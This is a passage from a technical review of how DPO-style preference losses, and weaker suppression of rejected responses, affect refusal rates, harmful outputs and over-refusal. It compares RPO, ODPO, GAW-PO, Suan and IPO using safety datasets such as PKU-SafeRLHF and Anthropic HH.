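*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* points out that filtering out similar pairs also discards any useful information they contain. Its method, ComPO, tries small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether each one makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines these yes-or-no results into an update. The paper reports better win rates than existing methods. But win rates measure general answer quality, so they don't show whether the discarded pairs would help a model refuse.

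Filtering the training pairs weakens the safety case for a gentler loss. If a few pairs of clearly different responses are enough to increase refusals under ordinary DPO, the problem comes at least as much from which responses developers suppress as from how strongly they suppress them.

### Whether a weaker push is enough

In theory, suppressing the rejected response less should help keep the chosen response probable when the two are similar. For example, if $g_r\cdot g_c$ is 1.25 times $\|g_c\|^2$, a small step of ordinary DPO lowers the chosen response's probability, while DPO-Shift with any $f$ below 0.8 raises it. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that giving the chosen response more weight than the rejected one adds a positive term to the growth of the chosen response's probability. But this result concerns the specific response recorded in the data, while the SORRY-Bench experiment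 measured how often the models refused in any wording.

Their comparison of refusal rates doesn't settle whether weaker suppression alone would restore refusals. It covers DPO on the original, filtered and human-labelled pairs, along with the added likelihood term. None of these runs lowers the weight on the rejected response while leaving everything else unchanged.

The likelihood term comes closest to weakening suppression. Razin and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.1 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1 for Gemma-2B-IT, with $\beta = 0.1$. At the first step, the push down on the rejected response is then about a third as strong as the push up on the chosen one for Llama, and about 5% as strong for Gemma. They trained with RMSProp, which rescales gradients much as AdamW does, so this ratio is probably what matters. By this measure, both models had weaker suppression, and they kept their refusals.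 But they also had many refusals to imitate, and imitation alone might have been enough to preserve the behavior.

Training on the same pairs with DPO-Shift, which adds no imitation term, would separate the two explanations. The recorded refusals should lose less probability than under DPO. If the models still refused less often, then keeping the probability of a particular refusal high would not be enough to keep a model safe.

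## The argument that rejected responses may be good but inferior

Preference data often includes rejected responses that have nothing wrong with them, and a pair of two refusals is an extreme case. An annotator who compares two decent recipes still has to pick one, and the label records only which one they picked. DPO then lowers the probability of the other recipe, just as it would for instructions for making poison. According to this argument, much of what strong suppression removes is acceptable text, and weaker suppression would preserve it without making the model more harmful.

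### Scaling the push to the quality gap

Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), which describes the training of a large open model, argues that DPO overfits and needlessly "unlearns" high-quality rejected responses because it widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses even when they are close in quality. A reward model had scored both responses in most of Nvidia's preference pairs. Some rejected responses scored only slightly below the chosen ones, and others scored far below.

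Nvidia's remedy, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), gives every pair its own target. Let $q$ be the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \sigma(\eta q)\log\frac{\sigma(\eta q)}{\sigma(\beta m)} + \big(1-\sigma(\eta q)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(\eta q)}{1-\sigma(\beta m)},$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale of the scores. It reaches zero when $\beta m = \eta q$, so a small quality gap calls for only a small reward margin. Differentiating gives $\beta\,[\sigma(\eta q) - \sigma(\beta m)]$ as the coefficient on both pushes. DPO's coefficient is $\beta\,[1 - \sigma(\beta m)]$, which is what RPO's becomes when the gap is infinitely large. In effect, DPO treats every rejected response as infinitely worse than the chosen one. A later paper, *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), describes the difference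 as one between knowing which response is better and knowing how much better it is.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, also scale the margin to the quality gap, but they put more emphasis on bad responses. They point out that an annotator will strongly prefer almost anything to a toxic answer. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha f(q),$$

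where $f$ is any increasing function and $\alpha$ controls how much the gap counts. The formula comes from adding random noise to the two estimated rewards. With noise from a Gumbel distribution, the chance that the chosen response comes out ahead is $\sigma(\beta m)$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that it comes out ahead by at least $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\beta m - \Delta)$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives DPO.

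The two methods treat close pairs quite differently. This table uses $\beta = 0.1$, $\eta = \alpha = 1$ and $f(q) = q$:

| Quality gap $q$ | RPO's first push, relative to DPO's | Margin $m$ at which RPO stops | ODPO's first push, relative to DPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 2 | 110% |
| 1 | 46% | 10 | 146% |
| 5 | 99% | 50 | 199% |

RPO barely updates the model on a pair with a gap of 0.2, whereas ODPO pushes the rejected response down slightly harder than DPO does. ODPO pushes less than DPO only if $f$ can be negative, as a logarithm is for gaps below 1. Otherwise, it protects good but inferior responses only relative to bad ones, which it pushes down harder.

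Both methods also scale the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one by the same factor, as SafeDPO's offset does. They therefore support learning less from close pairs, but not directly DPO-Shift, which weakens the downward push relative to the upward one.

The experimental support is moderate. Three rounds of RPO after DPO raised Nemotron's scores from 61.7 to 79.9 on IFEval, from 88.5 to 92.3 on GSM8K and from 7.90 to 8.22 on MT-Bench. But Nvidia used 300,000 pairs for RPO and 160,000 for DPO, and filtered the chosen responses less strictly for RPO. The comparison includes no model that had three more rounds of DPO on the same data, so RPO's loss may explain only part of the improvement. The stage-by-stage results also include no measure of harm.

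Amini and colleagues came closer to measuring harm by training models to avoid toxic text. Among the runs that no other run beat on both toxicity and drift from the original model, all used ODPO when trained on 8,000 or 9,000 preference pairs, and 57% did with 10,000 pairs. This supports pushing harder when the rejected response is much worse, but it is only weak evidence on whether developers can safely push less when the rejected response is good.

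### When both answers are right

In the UltraFeedback pair where both answers are "Female", no annotator could have had a reason to reject one of them. But if the two texts match token for token, DPO does no damage, because their log-probabilities are always equal. The margin stays at zero, and the push to raise the chosen answer's probability cancels the push to lower the rejected answer's. Under DPO-Shift, the expression in brackets becomes $(1-f)$ times the answer's gain, so training makes "Female" more probable.

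Almost identical pairs are a bigger problem. In another UltraFeedback example that Yang and colleagues quote, the chosen answer is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one is "Dan got coke out of the cooler". DPO's effects on "Dan" cancel because both answers begin with it. At the next token, DPO makes the comma more likely and "got" less likely, although both lead to a correct answer. DPO thus penalizes a good sentence for lacking the words "the protagonist".

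Unlearning that sentence might make the model a worse writer, but it wouldn't make it dangerous. We can't infer harm from lost quality without considering what the prompt asks for and whether each answer is safe.

### Four kinds of preference pair

Suppose a model can give four answers to a dangerous prompt. Two are refusals, with a probability of 30% each, and two are harmful, with a probability of 20% each. As in the earlier table of adjustable scores, a training step raises the chosen answer's score by 0.1 and lowers the rejected answer's score by $0.1f$. To a first approximation, the total probability of a harmful answer, which starts at 40%, changes by these amounts:

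| Chosen | Rejected | Change with full push ($f=1$) | Change with half push ($f=0.5$) | A weaker push means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Harmful | −2.4 points | −1.8 points | More harm |
| Safe | Safe | 0 | −0.6 points | Less harm |
| Harmful | Harmful | 0 | +0.6 points | More harm |
| Harmful | Safe | +2.4 points | +1.8 points | Less harm |

In this model, the effect of weakening the push depends only on whether the rejected response is harmful. If the harmful answers have a total probability of $H$ and the rejected answer has a probability of $p$, lowering the rejected answer's score by a small amount $s$ changes $H$ by

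$$-s\,p\,(1-H)\ \text{ if it is harmful}, \qquad +s\,p\,H\ \text{ if it is safe}.$$

Suppressing a safe answer raises $H$ because some of its probability moves to harmful answers. For an ordinary request, such as a request for a recipe, $H$ is close to zero, so even strong suppression of a safe rejected answer barely affects harm.

When the chosen answer is harmful and the rejected one is a refusal, weaker suppression is safer because it preserves more of the model's tendency to refuse. But it's a poor remedy, since training still makes the harmful answer more likely, by 1.8 points instead of 2.4. If the two labels were swapped, as SafeDPO does, training on the same pair would reduce harm.

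Real models share weights between answers, which gives a further reason to expect trouble from pairs of two harmful answers. Split each gradient into a part $u$ that both answers have in common and a remainder, so that $g_c = u + v_c$ and $g_r = u + v_r$. The direction of a DPO-Shift step is then

$$g_c - f g_r = (1-f)\,u + v_c - f v_r.$$

With $f = 1$, the common part disappears. With $f = 0.5$, half of it remains and reinforces whatever the two answers share. Weaker suppression should therefore reinforce refusal when both answers are refusals, and compliance with dangerous requests when both are harmful. The formula describes only a single small step, and Razin and colleagues' experiments show that ordinary DPO can reduce refusals even when every pair consists of two refusals. Still, the formula suggests that the same change to the loss could make a model safer when trained on one dataset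 and more dangerous when trained on another.

### How common each kind is

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used GPT-4o-mini to mark every response in two datasets as safe or unsafe. They covered 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and the 49,388 single-turn pairs in Anthropic's HH data. Their counts imply these shares:

| Chosen | Rejected | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH, single-turn |
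|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Harmful | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Harmful | Harmful | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Harmful | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The good-but-inferior argument applies to most rejected responses in the HH data, where 87.2% are safe, but to almost none in PKU-SafeRLHF, where about 98% are harmful.

Many pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF contain two harmful answers, probably because of where its prompts and responses came from. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that the responses came from three versions of Alpaca and that chat models were deliberately avoided. An uncensored model wrote 14% of the prompts. Models with little safety training will often answer a dangerous question both times they are asked.

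These shares also depend on which label determines the chosen response. Kumar and colleagues treated the safer response in PKU-SafeRLHF as the chosen one, which leaves almost no pairs with a harmful chosen response and a safe rejected one. *BSO* treats the more helpful response as the chosen one, so a harmful answer can be chosen over a safe one. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) found 51,166 pairs that the dataset labels as having one safe and one unsafe answer, out of more than 300,000, or about 17%. Switching from safety to helpfulness labels could therefore reverse the preference in up to about a sixth of the dataset, training the model to prefer the harmful answer in those pairs.

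An average over the whole HH dataset hides large differences between its helpful and harmless parts. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, found that the helpful part makes up about 73% of the data and covers subjects such as cooking and history. Its rejected answers have little to do with safety. They also read 4,200 chosen responses from the harmless part, where crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful answers. They judged that 43.7% were harmful and had been chosen only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 11.8% were acceptable refusals or explanations.

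If 43.7% of the chosen responses in that part are harmful and the alternatives were worse, nearly half of its pairs contain two harmful answers. Weaker suppression would therefore be riskiest in the part of the dataset that developers rely on for safety. The failed answers also make poor targets for any method that trains the model towards the chosen response, because the model could learn to avoid harm by producing nonsense.

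### Removing pairs with two safe or two harmful answers

Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tested what such pairs do to a model. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on SafeRLHF data after fine-tuning it on safe responses. When both answers in a pair were safe, they preferred the more helpful one, and otherwise they preferred the safer one. They then removed pairs whose answers had the same safety label:

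| Training pairs | Safety rate | Helpfulness | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | −1.62 | −3.50 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 | −4.88 |
| Without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 | −6.82 |

The paper doesn't make clear whether the last model's training data also excluded the pairs of two unsafe answers. If it did, every remaining pair had one safe answer and one unsafe answer.

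Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe made the model safer and more helpful. Each of those pairs had trained the model to give the less harmful of two harmful answers. Removing pairs in which both answers were safe raised the safety rate further, which supports the idea that suppressing acceptable answers can make a model more dangerous. For a dangerous prompt, the less helpful of two safe answers is probably often a refusal, so training the model to prefer the more helpful one would make refusals less likely.

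Deleting these pairs of two safe answers reduced helpfulness because they were the only pairs in which helpfulness decided the winner, so the model learned to be useful from them. Pushing less hard against the rejected answers could in principle preserve that learning while doing less damage to refusals, but Xu and colleagues didn't test that. Deleting a pair also removes the push toward its chosen answer, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of removing the push against the rejected one.

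Training the same fine-tuned model with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that the paper compares with DPO, produced a safety rate of 99.6% with no pairs removed. Pairs with two safe or two unsafe answers may therefore reduce safety less in RLHF, where a reward model scores the language model's own answers, but the results don't establish this.

Xu and colleagues also ran DPO in several rounds, each time on fresh answers from the latest model, ranked by a learned reward model. The safety rate reached 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after three. As the model became safer, more of its pairs must have consisted of two safe answers. Razin and colleagues worried about such pairs, but the safety rate didn't fall. Helpfulness stayed near −3 throughout, so the model may have become safe partly by giving unhelpful answers.

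### Whether the rejected response matters much

The dispute would matter less if the quality of rejected responses made little difference. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) report experiments on several tasks in which they kept the chosen responses fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones. DPO's performance changed little, whereas better chosen responses consistently improved it.

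Their explanation starts from a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss. Let $D_c(y\mid x)$ be the share of chosen responses to a prompt that are $y$, and $D_r(y\mid x)$ the share of rejected ones. If the two are drawn independently, the ideal model satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{D_c(y\mid x)}{D_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Preference tuning makes a response more probable if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues argue that changing the rejected responses often has little effect when the change involves answers that are rare among the chosen ones, since the model should seldom produce those answers anyway.

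That reasoning is weakest for harmful answers. If a harmful answer makes up 0.1% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected responses, the ratio is 0.01, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the formula multiplies the answer's reference probability by $10^{-20}$ before rescaling. If it makes up 0.1% of both, the ratio and the multiplier are both 1. The chosen responses are identical in the two cases, but the model learns to avoid the harmful answer only from the first dataset. This difference could easily go unnoticed in an average score on ordinary tasks.

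Pan and colleagues mention no safety test in the summary of their experiments, so their finding is about general performance. The theory also calls for some caution. According to one of its theorems, a response absent from the data keeps its probability, but other researchers have seen such responses gain probability during DPO. In Cai and colleagues' coding experiments, replacing real rejected programs with meaningless text did make the model worse.

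### Weakening the push token by token

A rejected response may also be partly good. Suppose a prompt asks for the total length of a journey as JSON, a structured data format, and the rejected answer has the right brackets but the wrong number. DPO pushes down the probability of both. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, October 2026) gives each token in the rejected response its own weight, so that training penalises the mistake more than the correct parts.

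To find the weights, they compute the gradient $g_t$ of each rejected token's log-probability. They compare it with $g_{\text{pair}}$, the gradient that makes the pair's chosen response more likely, and with $g_{\text{global}}$, the average of such gradients over the whole dataset. The score and the weight are

$$s_t = \max\big(g_t\cdot g_{\text{pair}},\ g_t\cdot g_{\text{global}}\big), \qquad w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{k}|s_{k}|}\right),$$

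where the maximum in the second formula runs over all tokens in the response. A high score means that pushing the token down would also undo what the model is learning from chosen responses. If three tokens score 4, 0 and −2, their weights are about 0.27, 0.50 and 0.62. DPO would give each a weight of 1.

The fraction inside the sigmoid always lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. GAW-PO therefore weakens the suppression of every rejected token, including those that are mistakes. The average weight in the paper was 0.489, and one control run gave every token that weight, which makes it DPO-Shift with $f = 0.489$.

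That control separates weaker suppression in general from weaker suppression in the right places. Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs with $\beta = 0.002$, which lets the model drift very far from the reference. They averaged the results over 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering:

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average score | HumanEval+ (coding) |
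|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random between 0 and 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 |

Ordinary DPO lost almost all of its performance at this setting. Halving the suppression of rejected responses across all tokens prevented most of this loss. Carefully choosing which tokens to suppress helped further, especially with code, where a wrong program can contain many correct lines.

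At the more usual $\beta = 0.1$, GAW-PO averaged 41.99 and DPO 41.02. That comparison is less convincing because GAW-PO used a learning rate five times as high as DPO's. When Dutulescu and colleagues used the same rate for both, the two methods performed similarly at this $\beta$.

None of the benchmarks measures harm, and the weights may not work as well on safety data. Most chosen responses in a general dataset are clear, well-organised answers, and $g_{\text{global}}$ represents what they have in common. Clear, well-organised instructions for a crime may be similar to $g_{\text{global}}$ and so get a weaker penalty. Comparing them with the refusal chosen in the same pair wouldn't correct this, because the formula takes the larger of the two similarities. The weights can't fall below 0.27, so some suppression would remain, but it could be weaker for the fluent parts of a dangerous answer.

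### Safety pairs in a recent training recipe

Developers can avoid part of the problem through how they build the preference pairs. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) describes how the Chinese video company Bilibili trained a small chat model. The comparison models date from 2023 and 2024, so the training recipe may be older than the report.

For each unsafe prompt, the rejected response was the fine-tuned model's ordinary answer. The team tried two kinds of chosen response. One was a refusal written by a person, such as a short apology with an invitation to ask something else. The other was a refusal the model wrote when instructed to refuse. For a question about making a computer virus, the model's refusal explained the danger and suggested ways to protect a computer.

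Li and colleagues used the model's own refusals as chosen responses. Human-written refusals were improbable under the fine-tuned model, and training toward them made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities. The recipe used ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, so these side effects changed with the source of the chosen response while the loss stayed the same. This fits Pan and colleagues' emphasis on chosen responses, although Li and colleagues report no safety scores for either version.

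The recipe doesn't mention a check on whether the ordinary answer was harmful. If the fine-tuned model already refused a request, the pair would contain two refusals. Training on pairs like that made Razin and colleagues' models refuse less.

### Why quality scores can't replace safety labels

RPO and ODPO need a score for each response, but a general quality score can't reliably show when weaker suppression is safe. A reward model like the one Nvidia trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples from the HelpSteer2 dataset might rate a detailed answer to a dangerous question almost as highly as a careful warning. With a gap of 0.2, RPO would suppress the dangerous answer only a tenth as strongly as DPO would, even though suppression matters a great deal in that pair. If both answers were harmless, the same small gap would be a good reason to suppress the rejected one less.

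A separate safety label would distinguish the two cases. A developer could then suppress the rejected answer at full strength when it is harmful and the chosen one is safe, and more weakly when both are safe. The developer could also drop pairs of two harmful answers, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, and swap the labels when the chosen answer is harmful and the rejected one is safe. More drastically, Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and a harmful rejected one, which by their percentages leaves about 10,900 of the original 92,840. That avoids suppressing good answers but discards every pair of safe answers.

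Any such rule depends on accurate labels, and automatic labellers disagree widely. GPT-4o-mini found about 3,950 pairs with a safe chosen response and a harmful rejected one in the single-turn HH data alone. *SAFER* (2025) used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to look for the same kind of pair among 161,000 HH pairs and found only 1,300. The two labellers can therefore agree on at most about a third of the pairs that GPT-4o-mini identified. When Llama Guard labels a rejected response safe and GPT-4o-mini labels it harmful, the choice of labeller would determine whether training pushes the model away from that response at full strength or more weakly.

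## What helpfulness and harmlessness evaluations show

### What a fair test needs

To test weaker suppression fairly, researchers would train several copies of the same model on the same preference pairs, with the same number of steps and the same $\beta$, varying only how strongly the loss pushes down the rejected response. They would measure how often each copy gives harmful answers to dangerous prompts. They would also measure how often it refuses harmless prompts and how good its ordinary answers are, because a model can avoid harmful answers by refusing everything or writing nonsense.

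The test also needs many prompts. If two models each answer 500 dangerous prompts and about 10% of the answers are harmful, their rates of harmful answers must differ by almost four percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Four recent comparisons of preference-tuning methods measure safety or something close to it. None of them measures how the number of harmful answers changes when only the suppression of rejected responses varies. They mostly compare whole methods that differ in several ways at once, so they are better evidence of which methods produce safer models than of why.

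### How Suan limits suppression

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, compared DPO, IPO and SafeDPO with a new method of their own, also called Suan. They measured harm, over-refusal and helpfulness for each. Suan's loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}} = -\log\sigma(\ell_c - \ell_r + \tau) + \beta\Big[\log\cosh\frac{a_c}{2} + \log\cosh\frac{a_r}{2}\Big].$$

The first term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one with the same coefficient, $\sigma(\ell_r - \ell_c - \tau)$. This coefficient depends on which response the model currently finds more probable, whereas DPO's depends on how much the two probabilities have changed since training began. In the recurring example, the chosen response starts at 0.4 and the rejected one at 0.1. With $\tau = 1$, the value used in the main experiments, the coefficient starts at 0.084. If the two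 starting probabilities were swapped, it would be 0.595, about seven times as large. DPO would start with the same coefficient in both cases. Suan therefore gives more weight to pairs in which the model finds the rejected response more probable.

The second term pulls both responses back toward their reference probabilities. The pull on either response never exceeds $\beta/2$, so it can't stop the model from correcting a badly ranked pair, but it eventually outweighs the first term on pairs that the model ranks correctly. In the example, if the chosen response's probability stays at 0.4 and $\beta = 0.1$, the two terms balance when the rejected response's probability has fallen to about 0.03. DPO would keep pushing it toward zero.

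Comparing total probabilities could cause problems on safety data, because long responses have much lower totals than short ones. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 20-token refusal is about $e^{40}$ times as probable as a 200-token set of dangerous instructions. Suan would barely train on that pair because the refusal is already far more probable, even if the model usually gave dangerous instructions in some other wording. DPO avoids this because it compares each response's probability with its probability under the reference model.

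### Results on eight models

Cherednichenko and Klypa used eight pre-trained models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3-8B. They first fine-tuned each model on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with example answers. They then applied each preference-tuning method to the fine-tuned models for one pass over roughly 27,000 entries from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used the default settings from the original papers for DPO, IPO and SafeDPO, but chose Suan's settings by testing on one of the eight models, which gives Suan an advantage.

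Four collections of malicious prompts (Malicious Instruct, HarmBench, AdvBench and SORRY-Bench) supplied the harmful output rates. The over-refusal tests used harmless prompts that sound dangerous, 100 from XSTest and 1,320 from OR-Bench. A judge model scored helpfulness from 1 to 5. Averaging the published scores over the eight models gives these results:

| Method | Harmful output rate | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Helpfulness, AlpacaEval |
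|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.30 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 |

The harmful output rates fit the view that weaker suppression leaves models more harmful. Suan's rate is almost twice DPO's, and IPO's is more than four times as high. IPO's safety gains, which Cherednichenko and Klypa describe as marginal, depend on the model. On HarmBench, IPO lowered Llama's rate from 39.1% to 9.9%, close to Suan's 8.2%, but Qwen's only from 35.6% to 28.5%.

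DPO's low harmful output rate doesn't fit the expectation that displacement makes models more harmful. On Gemma-2, the chosen responses lost a lot of probability under both DPO and SafeDPO, but the harmful output rate on HarmBench fell from 42.0% to 6.7% with DPO and 3.3% with SafeDPO. Much of the displaced probability may have gone to other refusals, including refusals of harmless requests. A Mistral model trained with DPO refused twice in the same answer when asked for the steps to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes.

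This is compatible with the fall in refusals that Razin and colleagues found on SORRY-Bench. Their models already refused most unsafe requests, so most of their pairs contained two refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa's models had learned to follow instructions from Alpaca and often complied, and the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF were used to pair safe answers with unsafe ones. Because the pairs contrasted safe and unsafe answers, the results provide little evidence about suppressing good but inferior responses.

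### Better judgement or more caution

DPO's lower harmful output rate may partly reflect a greater readiness to refuse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, offers a rough way to separate caution from the ability to recognise danger. Suppose a model gives every prompt a danger score and refuses those above a cutoff, and that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. Lowering the cutoff reduces harmful answers but increases over-refusal. Both can fall only if the curves move further apart.

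The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(1-h) + \Phi^{-1}(1-o),$$

where $h$ is the harmful output rate, $o$ is the over-refusal rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Combining the average SORRY-Bench rates with each over-refusal test gives:

| Method | Distance using OR-Bench | Distance using XSTest |
|---|---|---|
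| Fine-tuning only | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| IPO | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| DPO | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| SafeDPO | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Suan | 3.0 | 2.7 |

On OR-Bench, DPO seems to have done little except lower the cutoff. On XSTest, it also became somewhat better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. IPO left the distance roughly unchanged on both tests, so reduced caution may largely explain why it gave more harmful answers than DPO. Suan had the greatest distance on both tests, although its lead over SafeDPO on XSTest was tiny.

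The calculation treats every answer that isn't harmful as a refusal, which makes a model that produces nonsense look better than it is. It also compares averages over different sets of prompts. Still, it suggests that a method that limits suppression can give harmful answers more often than DPO and yet be better at choosing what to refuse.

### When poor answers count as safe

SafeDPO had the lowest harmful output rate and by far the lowest helpfulness. On Gemma-2, its helpfulness score on AlpacaEval was 2.13, compared with 4.37 after fine-tuning and 2.81 before any fine-tuning. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.3% to 33.2%. The model may produce less harmful output because it is less able to answer requests of any kind. SafeDPO did much better in Kim and colleagues' own experiments, so their default settings may not suit these models.

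DPO caused similar damage in some cases. DeepSeek-7B scored 19.7% on MMLU after DPO, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. In a separate test on Llama, DPO with $\beta = 0.01$ degraded answers so badly that Cherednichenko and Klypa consider the model's harmful output rate uninformative.

Before fine-tuning, Falcon3-7B gave harmful answers to 21.3% of the Malicious Instruct prompts. After it learned to follow ordinary instructions, that rate rose to 50.0%, and its helpfulness on AlpacaEval rose from 2.99 to 4.34. The lower rate before fine-tuning probably reflected poor instruction-following more than caution.

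A harmful output rate needs a helpfulness score alongside it, preferably from the same model at the same sampling settings. Even the two measures together can miss damage that appears only on dangerous prompts. Reading a sample of the answers to those prompts would show whether the model is refusing, changing the subject or producing nonsense.

### Weakening both pushes inside Suan

Cherednichenko and Klypa came closer to a fair test by training Llama-3.1-8B with five values of $\tau$ while keeping $\beta$ at 0.1. When the model assigns both responses equal probability, raising $\tau$ from 0.5 to 3 lowers the coefficient on the two pushes from 0.38 to 0.05. The pull toward the reference model stays the same, so it becomes stronger relative to the pushes.

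| $\tau$ | Harmful output rate, Malicious Instruct | Over-refusal, XSTest | Helpfulness, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 9.1% | 4.51 |
| 1.0 | 9.8% | 7.0% | 4.60 |
| 1.5 | 11.0% | 8.1% | 4.56 |
| 2.0 | 12.3% | 8.3% | 4.54 |
| 3.0 | 11.5% | 8.7% | 4.52 |

Harm does not rise or fall steadily down the table, even though the push on an evenly matched pair is eight times weaker in the bottom row than in the top row. The differences are probably mostly noise. The paper's main results also include Llama with $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, but with an over-refusal rate of 6.2% and a helpfulness score of 4.46. That helpfulness score differs from the table's score for the same setting by more than the whole range of helpfulness scores in the table.

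The result is mild evidence that weaker suppression doesn't necessarily make a model more harmful. It can't isolate the effect of suppression, because $\tau$ weakens the push toward the safe response just as much as the push away from the harmful one, and these two changes could have opposite effects that cancel out.

Cherednichenko and Klypa also varied $\beta$, which works differently in Suan and DPO. In Suan, $\beta$ multiplies only the term that pulls the model toward the reference model, and larger values reliably kept the trained model closer to it. In DPO, $\beta$ scales the reward margin inside the sigmoid, and changing it didn't predictably limit how far the model drifted from the reference. Setting $\beta = 0.1$ for both methods therefore doesn't constrain them equally.

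### An odd pattern in the results on Anthropic's data

Cherednichenko and Klypa repeated the training on 50,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH data. Most rejected responses in that dataset are safe, so the experiment could have tested the argument about good but inferior responses. But they report only helpfulness for these models, with scores they describe as slightly lower than after training on PKU-SafeRLHF.

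The AlpacaEval scores follow a pattern that separate training runs on eight different models would be very unlikely to produce. Multiplying DPO's eight scores after PKU-SafeRLHF training by 0.88 reproduces its eight scores after HH training, to within rounding. The same works for IPO with 0.90, SafeDPO with 0.84 and Suan with 0.92.

These scores may have an innocent explanation, such as a placeholder that nobody replaced. Until someone provides one, they shouldn't count as evidence about HH. They are also a reason to be cautious about the paper's other results, including the ones that favour Suan. The code and data are public, so other researchers can rerun the experiments.

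### Eleven methods on one Falcon model

An older experiment found IPO to be among the safest methods. In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) trained a chat version of the open model Falcon 11B with eleven preference-tuning methods. They used 47,077 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, with the less harmful answer in each pair as the chosen response.

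Their tests used the ALERT benchmark, which has about 14,000 ordinary dangerous prompts and 31,000 adversarial ones that try to get around a model's refusals. Llama Guard 3 marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The best combined safety score was 99.90%, up from 57.64% before training. This table gives the rates of unsafe answers for some of the methods, along with accuracy on two general benchmarks:

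| Method | Unsafe, ordinary prompts | Unsafe, adversarial prompts | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 35.6% | 45.6% | 1.2% | 38.7% |
| ORPO | 33.7% | 33.1% | – | – |
| Noise contrastive alignment | 2.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 37.1% |
| KTO | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 36.3% |
| DPO | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| Robust DPO | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 38.7% |
| IPO | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 27.4% |

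Alami and colleagues emphasise the drop in mathematics scores, but the model could barely solve any of the problems to begin with. A fall from 1.2% to 0.4% is weak evidence of what preference tuning would do to a model that is good at mathematics. IPO's 11-point drop on IFEval is more worrying, since it suggests that the safest models may have become worse at following instructions.

The evaluations didn't measure over-refusal. The models still followed many harmless instructions on IFEval, but those prompts don't sound dangerous, so they wouldn't show whether a model refuses anything vaguely risky.

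IPO's ranking near the top conflicts with its weak results in the comparison with Suan. How strongly IPO suppresses rejected responses depends heavily on its target margin, and the starting models, datasets and training settings also differed. A method's name evidently isn't a reliable guide to how much it suppresses harmful answers.

### Why noise contrastive alignment may have kept a better balance

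Alami and colleagues concluded that noise contrastive alignment (NCA) offered the best balance of safety and general ability. For a preference pair, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log\sigma(\beta a_c) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta a_c) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta a_r).$$

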